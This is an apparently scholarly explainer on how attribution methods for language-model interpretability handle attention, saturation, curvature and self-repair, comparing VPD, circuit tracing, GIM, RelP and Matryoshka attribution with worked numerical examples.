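In a small example of an attention pattern, a head at the end of a text can attend to two earlier names, "Sally" and "Tom", and every vector is a single number. The query is 1, and the key is 1.0986 (the natural logarithm of 3) at "Sally" and 0 at "Tom". Multiplying each key by the query gives scores of 1.0986 and 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which gives 3 and 1, and divides each by their sum to get attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

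The value is 4 at "Sally" and −4 at "Tom". The target's activation is the head's output:

$$0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 2$$

If we hold the attention pattern constant, each value's attribution is its attention weight times the value, and no gradient reaches the query or the keys. If the gradient passes through the pattern, we also need the derivative of the output with respect to the score at "Sally". This derivative is the attention weight times the difference between the value and the output, or 0.75 × (4 − 2) = 1.5. Multiplying this derivative by the score gives an attribution of 1.65 for the key at "Sally", and the query gets the same.

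| Source | Attribution, pattern constant | Attribution, gradient through pattern | Drop in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at "Sally" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Value at "Tom" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Key at "Sally" | 0 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Key at "Tom" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 5.3 | 6 |

When the attention pattern is held constant, the edges add up to the target's activation and show exactly what the head moved, but not why the head gave "Sally" a weight of 0.75. The edges would be the same whether "Sally" got that weight because it was nearby or because it was a name following "Aunt".

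Letting the gradient through gives credit to the key and the query, but the edge attributions no longer sum to the total effect. The score is a product of query and key, so removing either one removes the whole score, and both get credit for the same effect. The estimate of 1.65 is also below the true drop of 2, because the softmax is curved.

Holding attention patterns constant can leave out the most important part of explaining a prediction. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, features for "Sally" at the earlier position feed directly into the output "Sally". This connection is real, but the graph doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy. The researchers report many such cases, in which constant attention patterns make their graphs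 "essentially useless".

Experiments that hold the same things constant as the graph won't reveal the gap. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when researchers change a feature but keep the attention patterns fixed, the direct edges are almost certain to pass the test, because the experiment uses the same linear weights as the graph.

### What VPD holds constant

VPD works inside the original model, with no transcoders, and its query and key subcomponents can be nodes in the graph.

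Bushnaq and colleagues describe only one kind of stop-gradient, at subcomponents other than the source. Their published graphs show that the gradient passes through the attention pattern. In the graph for "The princess lost", an edge runs from a key subcomponent at "princess" to an attention output subcomponent at "lost". This edge would be 0 if the attention pattern were held constant. They also warn that gradient attributions are too small when a softmax is saturated, with nearly all the attention on one position. That problem arises only if the gradient passes through the softmax.

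The same graph has an edge from a subcomponent of an MLP's first matrix to one of its second matrix, so the gradient also passes through the neurons. It is unclear whether it passes through the normalisation denominators too, though the lack of a stated stop-gradient there suggests that it does. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that the norms will be easy to understand because they can express little, but the choice of whether to stop the gradient there affects whether the edges into a target can sum to roughly its activation.

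VPD's edges therefore describe the real model, but only for small changes around its current values. Circuit tracing gives exact contributions, but in a model altered to make them exact. Neither is better for every purpose. If the interesting part of a prediction is which position a head attends to, a graph that holds attention patterns constant cannot explain it, even if its contributions are exact.

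### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Before the softmax, an attention score is easy to take apart. If $x_q$ is the normalised stream at the position that attends and $x_k$ the one at the position it might attend to, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to recover what the earlier graphs left out. They write both streams as sums of features, plus a bias and an error, and multiply out:

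$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^\top W_{QK}\, f_j + \text{terms with the bias or the error}$$

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Ranking the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

The researchers also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between transcoder features can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. They learn these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. Each edge then passes through at most one head in a row, so they can calculate each head's contribution to it. However, the gradient has to pass through the MLPs again, so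 those parts of the edges are no longer linear.

The method shows in more detail how the model predicts "Sally" after a second "Aunt". One group of heads copies "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", because first-name features on the query side match title features on the key side. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and therefore to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns constant, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

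Sometimes the model's answer depends mostly on the attention pattern. Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" it answers "No". In both cases the graph traces back to features on the word "banana", and the differences between those features don't explain the different answers. But different heads carry the information. A match between "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of one group of heads and lowers those of another, while "red" and "banana" have the opposite effect. One group outputs a signal for a plausible statement, and the other outputs a signal for a discordant one. When the researchers strengthened a feature for "red" and weakened one for "yellow" in the "yellow" prompt, only on the query side of these heads, the answer changed to "No".

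This method explains attention scores, but attention depends on how those scores compare. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a pair of features that adds 5 at every position would rank near the top of the list without affecting attention. Kamath and colleagues can see the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

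*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the product of queries and keys into low-rank parts that people can interpret, without using features from an autoencoder. It finds parts that correspond to categories of meaning in large language models.

### Query-key pairs in VPD

The VPD subcomponents already split the query and key matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues get a similar expansion without training anything more. For a head $h$ and two positions $t$ and $t'$ at distance $\tau$, the score is

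$$\sum_{c,\,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}^\top x_t\big)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(V_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'}\big),$$

apart from the small remainders that the subcomponents miss. The outer factors are the activations of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and measures how well the two fit together. It contains a rotation $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance between the positions, so it also shows whether a pair favours nearby or distant tokens. Kamath and colleagues left such positional effects out of their account of Aunt Sally.

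Layer 1 of the small model has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 query-key pairs. Each subcomponent can span every head in its layer, and most do, so one pair can produce the same behaviour in several heads.

The clearest case is attention to the previous token. One head in layer 1 puts about 60 percent of its attention there on average, and several others do so less strongly. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 seemed the likely causes, because they have the largest weights in their matrices and are causally important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, respectively. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

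Bushnaq and colleagues tested the pair in two ways. Ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents made no distinguishable difference. When they removed only the pair's term from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads.

Removing the term is the more specific test, because ablating query subcomponent 316 also disrupts another behaviour. Together with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, subcomponent 316 directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often at longer distances. The pair for the previous token may also have several functions. In an online discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method would have difficulty separating circuits in one layer that are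 all in use at every position.

Pairs also explain why a query subcomponent can be active without being causally important. Query subcomponent 308 activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually causally important only after words like "it" or "there", so it usually matters in "it is" but not in "she is". The key subcomponents it matches respond to "it", "there" and "here". Without one of these words earlier in the text, the query has no key to match and hardly changes the attention pattern.

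The gradient combines all of a key subcomponent's matches into one number, so an attribution edge from that subcomponent does not identify which query it matched. The pair expansion does identify the query, but it ends at the score and does not show what the head then moved. For each choice of what to hold constant, the table shows which part of the question the calculation answers.

| Held constant | What an edge or term means | What it cannot show |
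|---|---|---|
| Other components only (VPD, though its treatment of denominators is unclear) | The source's estimated influence on the target near the current values, including influence on where heads attend | An exact split of the target's activation, or the full effect of removing a source behind a saturated softmax |
| Other components and normalisation denominators | The same influence, with the stream's scale fixed | Suppression of old information by a growing stream |
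| Other components, denominators and attention patterns | What the source sends to the target, given where the heads attended | Why the heads attended there |
| Denominators, attention patterns and MLP outputs, with transcoder features as nodes (circuit tracing) | The source's exact contribution to the target feature before its threshold, on one prompt | Why the heads attended there, or whether the original MLPs work in the same way |
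| Denominators, with the calculation ending before the softmax (query-key pairs) | A pair's exact contribution to one attention score | How scores at different positions compete, or what the head moved |

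## When gradients misjudge a component's importance

Gradient attribution relies on a derivative, which is reliable only for small changes, while ablation often makes a large change. The two methods agree if the target changes linearly as the component is reduced to zero. Otherwise, their results can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

Most research on these errors concerns a component's total effect on the output. The standard experiment is activation patching, which swaps one component's activation between two prompts. Attribution patching estimates the result by multiplying the change in the component's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Gradient estimates for edges between components have similar errors wherever the gradient passes through a nonlinear operation.

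### Saturation

A function is saturated where its output hardly changes even though its input does. Softmax saturates when one score is far above the others.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions. The weight on the first is $w(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where the gap $d$ is the first position's score minus the second's. Suppose also that the gap is 8 and that all of it comes from a single source.

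| Gap | Attention weight | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Gradient times activation gives an estimate of 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.0027. Ablating the source reduces the gap to 0 and lowers the attention weight by about 0.50, so the estimate is too small by a factor of almost 190. The derivative is correct, but it was taken where the curve is nearly flat.

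Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the derivative over the whole path from "source removed" to "source present":

$$8\int_0^1 w'(8t)\,dt = w(8) - w(0) \approx 0.50$$

This equals the ablation effect exactly, because the small changes along the path add up to the total change. In practice one can average over only a few points, and the result depends on where they are. The four gaps 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 0.499, but 2, 4, 6 and 8 give only 0.25 because they miss the steep part of the curve near zero.

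For components inside a language model, the usual version of integrated gradients moves the input gradually from one prompt to the other, averages each component's derivative along the way and multiplies that average by the component's total change. The exact version multiplies each small change by the derivative at that point and adds up the results. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that the two versions agree closely on standard tasks. Each point on the path requires another backward pass.

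In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction that needs less compute. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, they found many important components that attribution patching had ranked far too low. These were mostly queries and keys, and patching many of them greatly changed the attention weights. Such a change, combined with a near-zero gradient, is a sign of saturation.

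Their correction recalculates the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

$$\text{estimate} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w)\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial w}$$

In the two-position example, the bracket is correctly −0.50. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes, but it doesn't help with nonlinear steps later in the model.

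### Curvature in the rest of the network

Gradients can also overestimate an effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input $x = 3$ that feeds both a query, $4x$, and a key, $5x$. The attention score is their product, $20x^2 = 180$, so removing the input lowers the score by 180. The derivative is $40x = 120$, so gradient times activation is $120 \times 3 = 360$, twice the true effect.

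The error comes from curvature, and the second derivative can correct it. Here the second derivative is 40, and subtracting $\tfrac12 \times 40 \times 3^2 = 180$ gives the right answer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same idea to language models. If $M$ is a score read from the output and patching changes a component's activation by $\delta$, then

$$\text{true effect} = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

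where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching keeps only the $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ term.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, rather than from the nonlinear function closest to the component, such as a neuron's own activation function. The curvature measured all the way to the output was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, which was worse than making no correction.

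The full matrix $H$ is far too large to compute, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass. Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, which for the query-key product is 180/360 = 0.5. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to check, but a high score doesn't show that an estimate is wrong.

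The main tests use indirect object identification, a common task in which the model must complete a text such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
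|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order formula. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps, and computing the gradient and curvature at each, brought the error below its original level.

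Saturation causes a similar problem. In the two-position softmax, the reliability score is 4, which is a clear warning. But one correction raises the estimate only from 0.0027 to 0.013, because the curvature is also close to zero at a gap of 8. Four steps raise the estimate to 0.45.

These errors can change which components researchers study. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. With enough points, integrated gradients along the patch should match the measured effect exactly, so the 41 percent error on Gemma means either that ten points are far too few or that something else makes the estimate differ from the measured effect.

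### Paths that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output through several paths with opposite signs, so a modest error on one path can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a component's direct effect is +10 and its effect through a later layer is −9, so its total effect is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the effect through the later layer by 10 percent, that effect becomes −9.9 and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

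Kramár and colleagues look for cancellation by dividing a component's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio is 10 in the example. Among components with any direct effect, the median was 0.77. Of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly for this reason, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

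The proposed remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer, using a stop-gradient to block the gradient through that layer's output, and then combines the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −9.9 leaves an estimate of 10, which shows that the component matters. In a 24-layer model, the combined score for this component would be about 0.53 instead of 0.1. Because GradDrop adds up absolute values, its score is good for finding overlooked components but reveals little about the sign of their effects.

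Each direct edge in an attribution graph measures only the direct path between two components, so an opposing path through another component can't cancel it out. The problem returns when researchers use total effects to choose which components to include in the graph.

### Backup components

Removing an important component sometimes changes little because another part of the model compensates, an effect called self-repair. Edin and colleagues list several known causes. Backup attention heads become active when the main head is missing. Some MLP neurons normally erase part of what earlier layers wrote, and stop when there is nothing to erase. Normalisation also contributes, because removing one part of the residual stream shrinks the denominator, which enlarges the rest.

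Suppose a main component writes $a = 3$ to the output, and a backup writes $\max(0,\, 2.5 - a)$, which is 0 as long as the main component works. Removing the main component switches on the backup, so the output falls only from 3 to 2.5. The gradient attribution is 3, because the backup's derivative is zero while it is off. Integrated gradients gives 0.5, the same as the ablation.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The main component supplied all of the output on this run, and removing it together with its backup would lower the output by 3. Removing the main component alone lowers the output by only 0.5, which matters to someone who wants to disable the behaviour. A large gradient attribution combined with a small ablation effect is therefore a sign of a backup, which can be checked by ablating the suspected backup as well.

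Attention has a form of self-repair that both methods miss. Edin and colleagues describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the score for either of the first two positions moves all the attention to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves the attention to the third position, and the output drops to 0. The gradient with respect to each score is zero too:

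$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here $z$ is the output, $a_j$ is a score, $s_j$ is an attention weight, and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. If all the positions with noticeable attention contribute equally, the differences in the bracket are zero.

Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping only one doesn't save him, so each soldier's contribution shows only when both are stopped. They found this kind of self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

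Edin and colleagues' correction applies only in the backward pass. It recalculates the softmax with a temperature of 2, halving all the scores first, which makes the attention weights more even. In the example, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the derivative for each of the first two scores is 0.0098. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the derivative roughly doubles to 0.021. This is meant to approximate the effect of removing several scores at once. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes every change affects all the interacting scores, which isn't always true.

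### Rewriting the backward pass

The temperature change is one of three modifications in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). GIM belongs to a group of methods that need only one backward pass but replace some derivatives with other numbers. AttnLRP and RelP, also in this group, come from an older approach called layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards from the output and is designed to keep the total credit the same at every layer.

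| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation denominator | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Neuron's activation function | Output divided by input | Output divided by input | Ordinary derivative |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half the derivative | Half the derivative | Half the derivative |
| Attention weight times value | Full credit to the value | Half to each | Half to each |
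| Softmax | No gradient | Ordinary derivative | Derivative at a temperature of 2 |
| Query times key | No gradient | Half to each | Half to each |

The halving rule fixes the double counting in the query-key example, reducing 360 to 180. But if a source feeds only the key, the ordinary gradient through the product is already correct, and halving it makes it half what it should be. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is an oversimplification.

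Replacing a neuron's gradient with its output divided by its input fixes the error in the earlier GELU example. The attribution becomes 0.84, which is exactly how much the output would fall if the only source were removed.

This may be why RelP improves MLP results so much. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimates with activation patching results on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Gains were smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. Like circuit tracing, however, RelP holds attention patterns constant, so its estimates leave out the effect of queries and keys on where a head attends.

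Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and patches the rest with activations from another prompt. The score, CPR, reflects how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients, 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 0.27 for a random ranking. On the benchmark's other score, which ignores the signs of attributions, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients.

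Another experiment used GIM to score the words of an input and measured how far the prediction fell without the highest-scoring words. GIM and AttnLRP were often close, and each did better on some datasets. On yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, GIM scored 0.69. The score fell to 0.36 without constant denominators and to 0.45 without halving. It fell only to 0.68 without the temperature change, which corrects for attention self-repair and is the most original part of the method.

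Zhang and Wang, by contrast, found that GIM estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the GPT-2 indirect object task, its error was 55 percent, against 18 percent for attribution patching. The two sets of results are compatible because Zhang and Wang patch one component at a time, while GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several together. A method's accuracy depends on the experiment used to measure it, so researchers should choose an experiment that matches the intervention they plan to make.

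### Joint effects that separate scores cannot express

Even scores that exactly measure the effect of removing each component alone may fail to predict the effect of removing several together. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one changes nothing, so each should score 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If the output instead requires both components, each should score 1, but removing both lowers the output by 1, not 2. In both examples, no pair of scores can match the effect of removing each component alone and also add up to the effect of removing both.

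One can still look for the scores that fit best on average. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed random groups of components many thousands of times, used linear regression to fit one score per component to the results, and tested the scores on new random groups. When they removed 5 percent of an image classifier's 22,720 components at a time, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.65. Scores from ablating each component separately reached 0.34, and gradient-based scores reached 0.17.

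Exact measurements of single ablations also predicted joint ablations poorly, so the gradient is not the only problem. The gap widened when more components were removed. The differences were smaller for a vision transformer, at 0.76, 0.65 and 0.54. The fitted scores take a lot of compute, since the classifier needed 100,000 forward passes per image for its dataset of ablations. These scores also depend on how many components are removed at a time.

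### Why parameter decomposition stopped selecting components with gradients

Gradient errors are especially harmful when a method uses gradients to choose which components to train, as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition did. If saturation made a component's gradient vanish, the method could leave that component out and train others to perform the same function.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq and colleagues give this use of attributions as one of three reasons for replacing the older method. The others are the older method's memory use and its sensitivity to settings such as the number of components to select per input, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

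SPD instead learns which subcomponents can be removed, using causal importances and random masks, both later reused in VPD. A separate small network predicts each importance from that subcomponent's activation alone. Gradients still train the importance values but no longer directly determine which components matter.

If the source in the two-position softmax has an importance of 0, its random multiplier is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the attention weight falls by 0.086 on average. This is more than 30 times the gradient estimate, but still well below the 0.50 for full ablation, because most partial ablations leave the softmax saturated. VPD chooses its ablations adversarially, so it doesn't rely on chance to produce a damaging value.

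Removing subcomponents in random combinations also reveals backups. If two subcomponents can each do the same job and both have an importance of 0, some random draws weaken both and the output changes. The training loss is lowest when one of them has an importance of 1 and the other 0. The learned values then correctly reflect what the model can do without, but the choice between the two is arbitrary, and a subcomponent with an importance of 0 may still have contributed to the output.

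SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models its predecessor had handled, and in two harder ones where the predecessor did poorly. But SPD also switched to rank-one subcomponents, so these results don't show how much of the predecessor's difficulty was due to gradients. VPD still uses gradients for the edges of its graphs, so a saturated softmax can still make an edge much too weak, though it can no longer cause the decomposition to miss a subcomponent.

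### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on a class of attribution methods. They consider a model with several input features, such as a loan-approval model that uses income and age. A user sees only a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near the current input, for example whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

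The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions $\phi_j$ of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs $X$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

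The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the region the user asks about, and that the possible models include functions with any behaviour inside that region and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Under these conditions, any rule for inferring the model's local behaviour from the attribution has

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

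in the worst case. Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Random guessing achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

Two functions of a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current input 1. The first function is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 2/3$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both increase by 1 between the baseline and the current input, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising the input slightly above 1 increases the first function's output and decreases the second's.

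Integrated gradients can still be useful despite the theorem. In the softmax example, its value of 0.50 is exactly the effect of removing the source. The theorem rules out using that value to predict the effect of smaller changes. Doing so here would be badly misleading, since lowering the gap from 8 to 7 changes the attention weight by only 0.0006. The ordinary gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, for small enough changes.

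The result also concerns guarantees over all possible models, and attribution methods might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on eight datasets and found that integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing. Ordinary gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tables of simple features, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model on many changed inputs. For components inside a model, the equivalent is to ablate or adjust them directly.

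### Learning a ranking instead of calculating one

*Matryoshka attribution* follows that advice, though it uses training instead of separate experiments. It learns one score per component, and only the order of the scores matters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
2. Give each component a mask value $\sigma(s + c_k)$, where $s$ is its score, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is a constant that makes all the masks add up to $k$.
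3. Run the model with each component mixed between its own computation and its activation on the other prompt, according to its mask.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

With three components that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows with the budget, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Because the budget changes at every step, one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes.

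After one training step with ordinary gradient descent, the method's expected scores are a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later steps differ because the masks are no longer equal and each component's gradient depends on which other components the mask has mostly removed. The scores can therefore reflect joint effects, although a single ranking still can't describe every combination of components.

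The researchers give two replies to the impossibility theorem. The formal one is that their scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding 5 to every score changes their sum but none of the masks, so the sum cannot have a fixed meaning. The more substantial reply is that the method optimises the task the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. Both replies are fair, but they only show that the theorem doesn't apply, and experiments are still needed to tell whether the rankings are any good.

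On the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses a secret test set, the method scored an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 percent. The researchers also applied it to a behaviour that a language model had learned through fine-tuning, and traced that behaviour to about 1 percent of the model's weights.

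The paper itself criticises the benchmark's score, CPR. The score has no upper limit because it measures how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer relative to the full model. Circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer much more strongly than the model does, which is what the method trains for. It isn't evidence that they reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately. The score also depends mostly on very large circuits, and a random ranking gets about 0.25 because the circuit eventually includes the whole model.

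Another proposed measure, compactness, counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. The method's lead is much smaller on this measure, and it is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on whether the ranking covers neurons, attention heads or other parts. Choosing small budgets more often during training puts the method ahead but lowers its CPR.

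## Finding the components behind one prediction

A short prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents, and most of them matter for predictions other than the one a researcher wants to explain. The small model uses about 205 per token, so the first three tokens of "The princess lost her crown" involve roughly 600. Some of these matter only for the prediction that follows "The", or for the probabilities of words other than "her" after "lost". To explain why the model predicts "her", Bushnaq and colleagues first prune the set to those needed for this prediction, then compute the edges between them.

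### Optimising importances for one token

VPD's causal importances describe what the model needs in order to reproduce all its output probabilities at every position. For a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues learn new importances on that one prompt, leaving the model and its subcomponents unchanged:

1. Run the trained importance network on the prompt. Subcomponents with an importance above zero become candidates, and all others keep an importance of zero.
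2. Give each candidate a new importance $\tilde g$, starting from the value the network predicted.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m = \tilde g + (1-\tilde g)\,r$, with $r$ between 0 and 1.
4. Run the masked model and compute the loss below.
5. Adjust the new importances to lower the loss, and repeat steps 3 to 5 a few thousand times.
6. Keep every subcomponent whose new importance is still above zero as a node of the graph.

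The mask formula is the same as in VPD's own training. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \lambda_3 \sum_{t,\,c} |\tilde g_{t,c}|^{\,p}$$

Both reconstruction terms are the negative log probability of the chosen token $y$ at the chosen position $t^*$:

$$-\log p_{\text{masked}}(y \mid x,\, t^*)$$

They differ only in how they set $r$. The first draws it at random for every subcomponent. The second uses four steps of gradient ascent to find values that make the loss as high as possible. For the princess prompt, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were 0.5 and $\lambda_3$ was 0.09.

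The last term is the sparsity penalty. With $p = 0.3$, lowering an importance from 1 to 0.1 only halves its penalty, while lowering it to 0 removes the penalty completely. The optimisation therefore tends to drop some subcomponents entirely instead of shrinking many a little.

The adversarial optimiser sets the masks only for the candidates, and the other subcomponents get random masks. The researchers limit the optimiser this way because it works on a single prompt and could tailor its ablations to accidental details of that text. Such tailoring is harder in VPD's training, where the optimiser has to reuse the same ablations on many texts.

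The reconstruction loss is lowest when "her" has a probability of 1, so it doesn't penalise a graph for predicting "her" more confidently than the original model, which gives it a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a version of the loss that would penalise this, by comparing the masked model's whole output distribution with the original's.

To test whether the adversarial part is necessary, they also pruned with plain masking, which sets $r$ to zero so that each mask equals its importance. This keeps the important subcomponents and removes all the others at once. Many other methods for finding circuits, the sets of parts that produce a behaviour, work similarly.

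### "The princess lost her crown"

The two pruning methods give very different graphs. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun for each graph under plain, random and adversarial masks.

| Prompt and pruning method | Subcomponents | Full model | Plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, adversarial pruning | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
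| Princess, plain pruning | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Prince, adversarial pruning | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

In the 150-node graph, the two strongest positive edges into "her" come from separate pathways. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost":

- The embedding of "princess", the vector that represents this token at the model's input, activates a subcomponent in the first MLP matrix of layer 0.
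- That subcomponent feeds the one in the second MLP matrix that responds to female names, among other things.
- A value subcomponent in layer 3 reads the result at "princess".
- Attention moves the information to "lost", where an attention output subcomponent raises the score of "her".

The key subcomponent in this attention step is causally important on almost every token, so the head seems to attend to "princess" simply because it is the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponent from the full model, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

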